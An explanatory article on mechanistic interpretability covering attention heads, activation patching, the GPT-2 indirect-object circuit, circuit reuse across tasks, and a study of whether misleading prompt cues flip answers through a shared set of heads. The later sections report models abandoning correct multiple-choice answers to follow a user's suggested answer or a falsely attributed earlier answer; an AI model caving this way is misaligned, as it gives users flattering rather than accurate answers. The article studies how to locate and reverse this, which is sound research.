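# Do Many Prompt Cues Pass Through One Default Circuit of Attention Heads?

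## Attention heads, circuits and what the claim says

Language models often change an answer when the prompt contains a hint, which researchers call a cue. For example, a model that picks the right option in a multiple-choice question may switch to a wrong one after the user adds "I think the answer is B". Other cues include an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.

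Most work has treated each kind of cue as a separate bias. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, report that in most of the models they tested, four kinds of cue act largely through the same few attention heads. These heads are small components, and a transformer language model has hundreds of them. A broader claim is that a model has one default circuit, a standard route by which wordings, hints and tasks of all sorts push it towards an answer. Whether this is true depends on what the claim means and on experiments that are easy to misread.

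### What heads and MLP blocks do

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

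Each layer contains a set of attention heads and, after them, an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", a small conventional neural network). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each position as a running sum, which they call the residual stream. The sum starts as the token's initial vector. Every head and every MLP block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. If x is the stream before an attention layer with twelve heads, the stream after it is

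x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

and the MLP block then adds a term of its own. Components have no other channel between them. A head in layer 9 can "read" what a head in layer 3 "wrote" only because the earlier output is still part of the sum.

An MLP block processes each token position on its own, so moving information from one position to another falls to the heads. At a given position i, a head compares a query vector, computed from the stream at i, with a key vector at each position j up to and including i. Softmax turns the comparisons into weights A_ij that add up to one. The head then outputs

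W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are matrices fixed by training. To say that a head attends to a token is to say that this token gets a large weight. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula has two separable halves: the weights settle which positions the head copies from, and the matrices settle what it copies and in what form.

In a simple case, a head at the last position of the prompt could put most of its weight on the letter B in "I think the answer is B" and copy that letter forward, which raises the logit of B. But the model's design doesn't require a cue to work through a few such heads. Head outputs add up, so two hundred heads could each push slightly towards B with the same result. We have to measure how many heads matter and whether they are the same ones for different cues.

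### A circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known worked example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They mainly measured the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 generated sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the other. The model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

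A person could solve the task by finding all the names, striking out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 heads carry out roughly this procedure. They sort them into seven classes:

- Duplicate Token Heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write into the stream that the name has occurred before, and where.
- Induction Heads signal the same thing by a different mechanism, which depends on Previous Token Heads: these copy information about each token to the position after it.
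- S-Inhibition Heads work at the last token. They attend to the second "John" and alter the queries of later heads, so that those heads give less weight to "John".
- Name Mover Heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.
- Negative Name Mover Heads push the other way, against the name they attend to.
- Backup Name Mover Heads do little of this work until someone disables the Name Movers, and then take it over.

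In their terms, a circuit is the subgraph of the model responsible for some behaviour. Its nodes are components such as heads, and its edges are the flows of information between them. To test their circuit, they disabled every head outside it. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's performance.

That is a good result, with two qualifications. First, the researchers left the MLP blocks running, and when they disabled all of those after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The "circuit of 26 heads" therefore also depends on MLP blocks that they did not analyze. Second, the circuit failed the hardest of their own tests. If it contained everything the model uses for the task, removing some of its heads should harm the isolated circuit and the full model about equally. A search for counterexamples found sets of heads whose removal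 made the two differ by up to 3.09 in logit difference, nearly the whole original effect.

Researchers still use the word "circuit" loosely. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) look for the IOI heads at work in a different task and note that the specifics of the term vary with context. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) treat "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they accept that the circuit found depends on the search method. On that definition, finding a circuit does not show that it is the only one.

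### Swapping activations between runs

Most of the evidence about shared heads comes from activation patching, in which a researcher overwrites part of the model's internal state with the state from a different prompt. This takes three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt on which the behaviour occurs, such as the sentence about Mary and John. The researcher saves the output of every head.
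2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a near-copy that lacks the relevant information. For IOI this can be the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. The researcher saves these outputs too.
3. In the patched run, the model processes one of the two prompts again, but the researcher replaces the output of a chosen head with the output saved from the other prompt. Later layers compute as usual from the altered stream, and the researcher records how the answer changes.

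Repeating the third run for each head shows which heads matter. Patching many heads at once tests whether a proposed set accounts for the behaviour.

The choice of prompts determines which components activation patching can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a prompt about Angela Merkel, which the model should complete with "Germany", and a matching one about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components that handle the difference between the two people. It misses components that ensure the answer is a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. For cues, the natural pair is the same question with and without the cue. Patching between these finds heads whose output the cue changes, but misses heads that process the question the same way in both runs.

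Patching can go in two directions. Denoising puts clean outputs into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Noising puts corrupted outputs into the clean run to test whether the clean outputs they replace are necessary to maintain that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show why neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other.

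Suppose component C produces the answer only if A and B both supply the right signal. Denoising one component at a time finds only C, because restoring A alone leaves B corrupted, and vice versa. Noising finds all three, since corrupting any one of them breaks the answer. If C instead needs a signal from either A or B, noising misses both, because corrupting one leaves the other to supply the signal. Denoising finds both, since restoring either one is enough.

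Real models contain both arrangements. A late head that depends on an earlier one behaves like the "and" case. The Backup Name Movers behave like the "or" case. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, although these heads do most of the copying in the intact model. So a small effect from removing a head is weak evidence that the head contributed nothing.

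Denoising has a further limit that matters for any claim about a shared circuit. A late head's clean output already contains the effect of every earlier clean component that acts through that head. Restoring the late head can therefore restore the answer even though much of the circuit lies upstream. Heimersheim and Nanda describe what denoising finds as a cross-section of the circuit. Two cues could take separate routes through the early and middle layers, meet in the same few late heads, and produce identical results in this test.

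In their main patching experiments, Gupta and colleagues take a head's output from the question without the cue and insert it into the run with the cue, at the last token of the prompt. Whether this is denoising or noising depends on the behaviour being explained. If the behaviour is answering correctly, the patch is denoising, and success shows that resetting these heads is sufficient to restore the correct answer. If the behaviour is giving in to the cue, the patch is noising, because that behaviour occurs in the cued run, and success shows that the cue's influence on this set of heads was necessary for the switch in answer. This necessity applies only to the set as a whole, since Gupta and colleagues also searched for individually necessary heads and concluded that there are none. Because the patch acts only at the last token, it does not show whether different cues share the earlier steps,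 which take place over the words of the cue itself.

Ordinary patching lets a changed output affect everything downstream. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, lets it affect only chosen targets, such as the queries of the Name Mover Heads. Researchers can therefore distinguish a head that acts on the answer directly from one that acts through another head. Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace their circuit back from the output one step at a time.

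Ablation removes a component's contribution without using a second prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a baseline. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over many prompts, and they used sentences with three unrelated names for that average. Averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which is half of what the model needs to solve the task. Ablation is less selective than patching because it removes everything a head contributes that varies between prompts. Cue-following may therefore fall after ablation because the model's handling of the question has been damaged.

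### Logit difference and recovery

Every patching result also depends on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, because components add to the residual stream and the logits are close to a linear function of it. A head that adds 1 to the logit difference therefore adds about 1 whatever the other heads do. In their example, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference also improves when a patch merely damages the model and so makes it less confident in a wrong answer.

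Studies of cues often use a count instead. A flip is a question the model answers correctly without the cue but answers with the cued wrong option when the cue is present. The caving rate is the share of correctly answered questions that become flips. Recovery is the share of flips that a patch turns back to the correct answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, but switches to the cued option on 40 of them when the cue is added. The caving rate is 40%. A researcher then patches eight heads, chosen beforehand on other questions, and 34 of the 40 answers return to the correct option, so recovery is 85%. Patching eight random heads restores 2 of the 40, or 5%. This is a baseline for the effect of disturbing any eight heads, and the chosen heads add 80 percentage points to it. With only 40 flips, the 85% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%.

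The heads must be chosen on questions other than those used to test them. A model with hundreds of heads will always have some that do well on a given 40 flips by chance, and testing them on those same flips would overstate how well they work.

Recovery also hides partial effects. Suppose that on one question the logit difference between the correct and the cued option is +3 without the cue and −1 with it (again, invented figures). A patch that raises it from −1 to −0.1 undoes almost a quarter of the cue's effect but doesn't count as a recovery. On another question, where the cue leaves the difference at −0.1, a patch that raises it to +0.1 counts as a full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that threshold measures can make one contributor among many look like the only one that matters, because it happened to move the answer past the threshold. A small set of heads can therefore show high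 recovery even if many other heads each carry a little of the cue's influence. It helps to report a graded measure as well. Gupta and colleagues use one they call susceptibility, the rise in the probability of the cued option when the cue is present.

### Five claims in one phrase

"Default circuit" is a loose phrase, not an established term. Gupta and colleagues write of a "shared circuit". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) uses "default circuit" for a different mechanism in Anthropic's model Claude, which is active from the start and leads Claude to decline a question unless an internal feature for familiar names inhibits it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text, and its "default pathway" bases answers on the picture. A sparse set of heads produces the exceptions, which are answers from stored knowledge that contradict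 the picture. This default is what remains after a few heads are removed, which is nearly the reverse of a default that consists of a few heads.

The claim becomes testable once it is split up. It has at least five parts, and evidence for one may leave the others untouched.

| Part of the claim | Measurement that bears on it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The set of heads is small | Recovery as the number of patched heads grows | Recovery climbs slowly, with no small set that does most of the work |
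| The same heads serve different cues | Heads chosen on some cues, then patched on flips from a cue left out of the choice | The chosen heads restore few flips for the omitted cue |
| The heads causally carry the cue's effect | Recovery against random sets of equal size, and the change in caving after ablation | Random heads do as well |
| The model uses this route unless something overrides it | Removal of the heads both in ordinary prompts and in prompts meant to engage another route | Removal has the same effect in both |
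| The heads stay the same across prompts, training and models | Repeated searches under new conditions, and transfer tests, which run a circuit found under one condition on the inputs of another | Circuits fail when moved to the new condition |

A circuit's size depends on what is counted. Wang and colleagues describe their 26 heads as 1.1% of the model, but they count each head once for every token position. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads. Size also has to be weighed against performance. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that a circuit that recovers 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than one that recovers 90% with 10%.

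Pooling cues can overstate how much they share. If a researcher pools four kinds of cue and picks the best eight heads, the set could consist of two heads for each cue and still restore most flips of every kind. Leaving one cue out of the selection, as Gupta and colleagues also did, guards against this. Comparing lists of heads takes less compute. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap (the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number found in either), which is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap expected by chance. Comparing lists can also understate sharing. Makou and colleagues found circuits that differed in their connections but performed the same function when run on each other's inputs.

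A positive result could also mean only that the shared heads write the letter of whichever option the model is about to choose. Every cue would then pass through them, but so would every answer given without a cue. The heads would still be shared, few in number and causally effective, but we would learn very little about cues. Attention patterns cannot settle the matter, because a head may attend to the letter B just because the model is about to answer B. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and base their causal claims on interventions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, requires four conditions for a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

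Recovery alone cannot show that a circuit is the default. If a patch restores 85% of flips, then on those prompts the cue acted through the patched heads, but the model might not use those heads when another route is available. To test this, an experiment has to supply the competing route and remove the heads in both conditions. The vision study did this, and ablating the sparse set of heads broke answers from stored knowledge but left most answers from the picture intact. An asymmetry like this gives "default" and "override" a testable meaning.

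Finally, stability means different things in different comparisons. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results support claims only about the prompts used. Between two stages of one model's training, a researcher can compare heads one by one, since head 24 of layer 17 in the earlier version has a direct successor in the later one. Heads in different model families don't correspond in this way. Gupta and colleagues found a small set of heads in the middle and late layers of each family, but the head numbers differed. "The same circuit" in models from different families can therefore mean at most that heads at a similar depth play a similar role, which is weaker than claiming the circuits are identical and harder to refute.

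## Circuits traced by hand and compared between tasks

Within a single model, researchers can check whether the same attention head appears in the circuits for two tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* is the first detailed comparison of this kind, based on two circuits that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick traced by hand in GPT-2 Medium. They worried that each circuit might explain only the task used to find it, in which case a full collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

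### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

One task was IOI, in which the model must give the name that the sentence does not repeat. The other was Colored Objects, in which the prompt gives one solved example, lists three objects (say a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter) and asks for the colour of one. The prompts look very different, but in both tasks the model must pick one of several items in the prompt and repeat it.

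GPT-2 Medium ranked the right name above the wrong one in all 1,000 IOI examples. On Colored Objects, its answer was always one of the three listed colours, but it was the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The researchers traced both circuits back from the answer by path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done, and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. The main heads they found are listed below, where "15.14" means head 14 of layer 15.

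| Role | Main heads | In IOI | In Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction | 6.4, 9.3 | Detect the repeated name | Detect the object named in both the list and the question |
| Content gatherer | 11.6, 11.7, 12.15 | Not in the circuit | Carry the object in question to the last token |
| Inhibition | 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 | Turn the movers away from the repeated name | Active, but no help |
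| Mover | 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 | Copy the remaining name | Copy a colour |
| Negative mover | 19.1 | Lowers the logit of the repeated name | Almost idle |

The two circuits together contain 32 heads, and 25 of these (78%) belong to both. The other seven are the three inhibition heads and the negative mover, which only IOI uses, and the three content gatherers, which only Colored Objects uses. Two sets of the same sizes as these circuits, drawn at random from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads.

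Both tasks begin with heads that detect a repetition and end with heads that copy a word, but they differ in the middle. In IOI the repetition marks a name to avoid, while in Colored Objects it marks the object whose colour the model should give. In a test of the middle step, preventing the content gatherers from attending to the question lowered accuracy to 35%, close to guessing. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

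To judge whether 78% is high, the researchers traced two more tasks in the same model. In Greater Than, the model is given a sentence about a war that began in 1732 and completes it with a later year of the same century. In World Capitals, it completes "The capital of France is". The Greater Than circuit had 18 components and shared three (17%) with IOI and four (22%) with Colored Objects. The World Capitals circuit had 16 and shared four (25%) with each of those two.

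These percentages overstate the contrast. Each of the two additional circuits includes nine MLP blocks, which the search for the IOI and Colored Objects circuits could not have found because it patched only heads. If only heads are counted, Greater Than shares three of its nine with IOI and four with Colored Objects, and World Capitals shares four of its seven with each. Colored Objects and IOI share 25 of 28, which is still a much higher proportion. But all four heads that World Capitals shares are movers, which attend to "France" and raise the logit of "Paris", a word that does not appear in the prompt. Some of the overlap between IOI and Colored Objects may therefore come from late heads that help to write many kinds of answer.

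### Making the idle heads work

A head that matters in two tasks may not do the same thing in both. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that two tasks will share a component even if they use different features within it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick therefore tested a prediction in addition to counting shared heads.

In Colored Objects, the inhibition heads attended to the three listed colours and to the answer of the solved example, but did not favour the wrong colours. Replacing their output with output from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%. The negative mover put most of its attention on the first token, which often means that a head is doing nothing. If the inhibition heads belong to a mechanism that works for any list of candidates, making them attend to the wrong colours should make the mover heads attend less to those colours, as happens with the repeated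 name in IOI.

The researchers changed only the attention weights of four heads. At the last token, they forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and no correct answer became wrong. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover.

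The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong, and that information is enough to solve the task. The gain from the negative mover in particular provides little evidence about a circuit, since this head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

The inhibition heads are more informative because their direct effect on the logits is too small to explain the improvement. Most of it had to come through later heads, which the researchers could check. On the 496 questions the model had already answered correctly, the movers' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. The movers' direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Across all heads outside the intervention, the change in a head's contribution correlated at 0.69 with its original direct effect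 on the answer, so the heads that responded were mainly the movers.

This is stronger evidence than overlap alone, because the researchers used a causal relation between particular heads in one task to predict how those heads would respond in another. If the two tasks just happened to use the same heads for different purposes, the researchers would have had no reason to expect that response.

However, the experiment shows what the heads can do when someone supplies the right signal. Without this intervention, GPT-2 Medium got no benefit from its inhibition heads in Colored Objects, so they are not part of a route that it uses by default for both tasks. The researchers suspect that the information about which object is in question arrives too late, because the content gatherers sit in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13.

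*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), a follow-up study on GPT-2 small, examined what inhibition heads pass on. It used singular value decomposition, which splits a head's weight matrix into a sum of parts that each write in a single direction. For most inhibition heads, one or two of the 64 parts accounted for most of the connection to a Name Mover Head. Replacing the output of head 8.10 with a vector along one such direction made the Name Mover avoid either the first or the second name in the sentence, depending on how the vector was scaled. The signal encodes a position in a list and no information about the name, which would explain how a mechanism found with names could also work on colours.

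They also built a Laundry List task, in which the prompt names several objects, repeats all but one, and leaves the model to supply the missing one. Setting three of these directions according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four. Here too the researchers supplied the position of the answer, and they had designed the task to engage these heads. That objection applies less to their observations on ordinary web text, where the inhibition heads were active mainly in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong. This suggests that the model uses these heads well beyond IOI, although activity alone doesn't establish what they contribute.

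### IOI with both names repeated

A circuit may also not hold when its task changes slightly. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small on prompts on which it should fail. Their DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" into the usual sentence about Mary and John, so that both names occur twice. TripleIO adds another sentence about Mary. Ruling out every repeated name leaves no answer on these prompts, yet on DoubleIO the model still prefers "Mary" to "John" about 89% of the time.

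They first ran the original circuit of 26 heads on 200 prompts of each kind, mean-ablating everything outside it. They later traced new circuits for the two variants. The table gives the logit difference in favour of the correct name.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

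The original circuit outperforms the full model on both variants, and on TripleIO its logit difference is 2.6 times as large. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test itself. Ablation cuts every word's path to the heads that detect repetition, except the path from the second "John". The isolated circuit therefore doesn't detect that "Mary" also repeats, and it suppresses "John" every time. The researchers call this S2 Hacking, after the label for the second mention of the subject.

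The full model has no such advantage, and its Duplicate Token Head 3.0, Induction Heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-Inhibition Head 8.6 treat the two repeated names about equally. In the isolated circuit, head 8.6 gives the second "John" more than twice as much attention as the second "Mary". Scoring this transfer test by accuracy alone would have suggested complete success, because the mismatch shows up only when the circuit is compared with the full model.

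Still, many heads kept their function. S-Inhibition Heads 7.3 and 7.9 strongly favoured "John" in both the circuit and the full model, which helps explain how the model still gets the answer right. The Previous Token Heads behaved almost identically in both. When Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new prompts, they found the same Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads, and no other head had a large enough direct effect to count as a Name Mover.

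The input to the early heads changed. The DoubleIO circuit needed ten additional edges from the second "Mary" to the three Duplicate Token Heads and the two Previous Token Heads. TripleIO needed ten more from the third "Mary". The original circuit has 110 edges, so edge overlap is 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. Head overlap is 100% for both. The additional edges let the inhibition heads suppress "Mary" too, which makes the circuit worse at the task but closer to the model.

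The 100% figure is partly due to the procedure, which began with the original circuit and looked for paths to restore. The repeated path patching is better evidence of reuse. The new circuits also reach only just under 80% of the full model's logit difference, so other components may well contribute.

Even this close match may hide some variation, since both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when "Mary" comes first in the sentence. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to Previous Token Head 2.2, which mostly attends to whichever name appears first. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports different circuits even for ordinary IOI prompts that differ only in the order of the names.

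### Verb agreement across languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compares far more conditions in less depth. It studies subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and six models: BLOOM-7B1, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. A typical prompt is "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language. It is paired with a prompt that has a different pronoun, which in many languages requires a different verb ending.

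For each pair, they patched one head at a time from the run with the right pronoun into the run with the wrong one, and recorded how much of the preference for the right ending each patch restored. This gives a map with one number per head. They then correlated the maps of different languages within the same model.

Among languages that change the verb with the subject, the mean correlation was 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.32, over 11,622 comparisons. The mean was lowest (0.50) for the change from third to first person plural and highest (0.69) for the change from first to second person singular. A correlation of 0.59 means one map accounts for about 35% of the variation in the other. This is well below what a common circuit would produce, and the spread is so wide that some pairs of languages must have nearly unrelated maps. The comparison uses absolute values, so a head counts as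 a match even if it supports the right ending in one language and works against it in another.

A second measure, the rise in the logit of the correct form, also works for languages in which the verb stays the same. On this measure, the maps for conjugating languages resembled one another much more than they resembled those for Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, so two maps from the same model are not automatically similar. English fell in between, and in all six models it came closer to the conjugating languages in the third person singular, where its verbs add an "-s". Gidi and colleagues conclude that languages share heads when they require the same grammatical operation.

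That is plausible, but noise could produce some of the same pattern. If the correct form is the same in both prompts, patching has less to restore, and maps made of small effects will correlate poorly regardless of which heads the model uses.

The evidence about the heads' roles is also coarser than in the GPT-2 studies. For heads that ranked in the top 20 in both languages, Gidi and colleagues measured how attention divides between the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and found a similarity of about 0.93 between languages. But most of the attention falls under "everything else". The average profiles of conjugating and non-conjugating languages, which they treat as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98 when calculated from their figures. Averages are smoother than single heads, so 0.98 isn't an exact baseline, but it suggests that 0.93 is weak evidence of a common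 function.

*The Same But Different* (2024) examined whether the same heads play the same roles in English and Chinese on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* also studied IOI, and found that in a multilingual model the signals between heads vary with the language even where the languages share a mechanism.

### Small models, similar tasks and copied answers

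Hand-traced circuits are valuable because we know what their heads do. A claim that two tasks share an inhibition head is much more specific than a claim that two maps correlate, and we can test it by changing what the head attends to. This detail comes mostly from GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium, and there are signs that the overlap between tasks' circuits shrinks in larger models.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick ran the first stage of their path patching on two larger versions of GPT-2 and compared the ten most important heads for each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, five of the top ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL acted as movers or negative movers on both tasks, although path patching ranked other heads higher for Colored Objects. A bigger model has more heads that can do the same job, and it may use different ones for different tasks.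 The comparison is preliminary, but it gives reason to treat the 78% overlap as a result about one model.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues found a related pattern in CodeLlama-13B (*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, 2026). Their prompts describe the contents of several boxes, add an object with an instruction such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and then ask what the box contains. They traced one circuit for objects in the initial description and another for objects added later, each with more than 100 heads. The two circuits shared a fair number of the heads that act at the last token, but very few of those that act earlier.

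They then replaced one group of heads at a time with its counterpart from the other circuit. Replacing the earliest group did the least harm, even though the two circuits shared almost no heads in that group. The different heads there evidently had much the same function.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the size of the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick say they picked Colored Objects because it seemed to need the same strategy as IOI. Their preliminary work on less similar tasks had found virtually no overlap with the IOI circuit. The 78% overlap therefore shows that substantial reuse between differently worded tasks is possible, but not how common it is, because they didn't choose the pair at random.

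Both tasks, like the box problems, also end by copying a word from the prompt. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) instead studies tasks where the answer is the next item in a series. It compares numerals, number words and months in GPT-2 small, and finds four heads (0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1) that matter for all three. Removing any one of them from the circuit reduced the logit difference by between 28% and 79% in every task. Tasks can therefore share heads without copying, although Lan and colleagues also chose their tasks for their similarity. Only one of the four, head 0.1, is among the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in the same model. This is evidence against a single set of heads for every task, and fits better with several sets that each serve a family of related operations.

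Misleading cues in multiple-choice questions all belong to one such family, because whatever the cue, the model answers with the letter of an option already in the prompt. Given the evidence from IOI and Colored Objects, we should expect different cues to share some late heads for that reason alone.

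## Patching the same heads under four kinds of misleading cue

To measure how far cues share a circuit in current models, Gupta and colleagues tested whether resetting one small set of heads reverses flips, whichever kind of cue caused them. A flip occurs when a model abandons a correct answer for the wrong one the cue suggests. This is the most direct test so far of the shared-circuit claim.

### Four cues and eight heads

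The questions come from a benchmark built to train models out of such biases. It draws on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag (likely continuations of a description), LogiQA (logic puzzles) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions). Each question has an uncued version and a version with one of four cues:

- A suggested answer is a sentence from the user such as "I think the answer is B".
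- A prior commitment is an earlier wrong answer that the prompt falsely attributes to the model.
- A distractor fact is an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.
- A wrong few-shot example shows the same question earlier in the prompt with a wrong label.

These cues may well work in different ways. A suggested answer can lead a model to defer to the user, and a prior commitment can lead it to stay consistent, while it could follow the few-shot example by copying its label. The cues also differ in strength, with caving rates ranging from 4% to 98% depending on the model and the cue.

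Gupta and colleagues reran the cued prompts on which a model had flipped. In each run, they replaced one head's output at the last token (the "answer position") with that head's output on the uncued prompt. They did this for every head in a band of middle layers and ranked the heads by how many flips each one reversed on its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the band covers layers 10 to 22, which contain 416 of the model's 1,024 heads.

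They then patched the top eight heads together on a second group of flips, with up to ten for each combination of cue and dataset. Each cue therefore counts about equally in the pooled result, however often it flips the model's answer.

| Model | Flips reversed by the top 8 heads | Flips reversed by the top 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
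| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed 2% to 5% of flips on average, and random sets of sixteen reversed 3% to 8%. The first three models each had just over 150 flips. Sampling error could move the Llama figure by about four percentage points either way and the Gemma figure by about seven. These margins could be somewhat larger because several flips can share a question, but the gap between chosen and random heads is far larger than the margins.

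Patching eight heads is enough to reverse nearly all flips in Llama and Qwen-7B, but Gemma-9B requires about sixteen. Recovery is the share of flips that patching reverses, so the 92% does not mean that 92% of the cue's effect passes through eight heads.

Qwen-14B is an exception, because patching sixteen heads still leaves 42% of its flips in place. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the effect is spread over more heads in this model. Their procedure may explain part of the shortfall, since they ranked its heads on only two of the four cues and tested them on all four. But Qwen-14B is also the largest model in these experiments, and Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had already seen the overlap between two tasks shrink in larger versions of GPT-2. The Qwen-14B result shows that a small shared set of heads is not universal, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend with size.

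A fifth model, Gemma-2-2b, is sometimes counted with the others. In this model, a set of seven heads reversed 80% of flips, but the researchers chose and tested the set using only suggested answers. The result supports the claim that the set is small but doesn't show whether different cues share it.

The choice of heads was not fully separate from the test. In Llama, two of every ten flips in the final test had also been used to rank the heads. The effect of this overlap must be small, because overall recovery was 92%, and even if every reused flip returned to the correct answer, about 90% of the other flips must have done so too. In Qwen-7B and Gemma-9B, the researchers extended the ranking to later layers after seeing the first results, using only suggested-answer flips. This gave them more freedom in the analysis but did not directly inflate the recovery, because they still tested the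 chosen heads on other flips. In all four models, a test flip could also share its question with a ranking flip that had a different cue.

### Leaving one cue out of the selection

The pooled result doesn't show whether the eight heads are one circuit or a combination of small separate circuits, one for each cue. To test this, Gupta and colleagues left out each of the four cues in turn, ranked the heads on the other three, and patched the top eight on flips from the omitted cue. If each cue had its own circuit, the top eight would not include the heads for the omitted cue, and recovery should fall towards the level of random heads, which was 1% to 6% here.

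| Cue left out of the selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 90% | 75% |
| Prior commitment | 98% | 60% |
| Distractor fact | 81% | 69% |
| Wrong few-shot example | 93% | 69% |

Leaving a cue out of the ranking hardly reduced the recovery of that cue's flips. Averaged over the four cues, recovery was about 91% in Llama, compared with 92% when the ranking used all four, and 68% in Gemma, compared with 69%. The top two heads in Llama and the top three in Gemma-9B were also the same whichever cue was left out. These results would be hard to explain if the selected heads were a union of separate circuits, and they are the study's best evidence that different cues act through the same heads.

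The differences between cues deserve less weight because each figure is based on 32 to 40 flips. The 60% for prior commitments in Gemma-9B, for example, is compatible with a range of about 45% to 75%. The researchers had planned to compare each result with the same cue's recovery when it was included in the selection, but they had not stored those values. Instead, they report that every figure is within 15 percentage points of the model's pooled recovery.

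They ran this test in only two models and left out Qwen-14B, where cue-specific heads seem most likely because resetting eight heads reverses fewer than half of the flips. High recovery in Llama does not rule out such heads there. A cue could have a few heads of its own as well as the shared ones, and resetting only the shared ones might still restore the correct answer.

### Readers and writers

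Gupta and colleagues also sort the heads by what they attend to from the answer position. A reader is a head whose strongest attention falls most often on the cued option's letter. A writer is a head that reverses many flips when patched but usually attends most strongly to something else. The names suggest a two-step mechanism in which readers pick up the cued letter and writers turn it into an answer.

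The patching results give little support to the first step. The researchers list three example readers each for Llama, Qwen-7B and Gemma-9B. Eight of these nine reverse almost no flips on their own and are missing from the top-eight sets. The exception is head 28 of layer 18 in Llama. The high recovery in these models therefore comes almost entirely from heads other than the listed readers.

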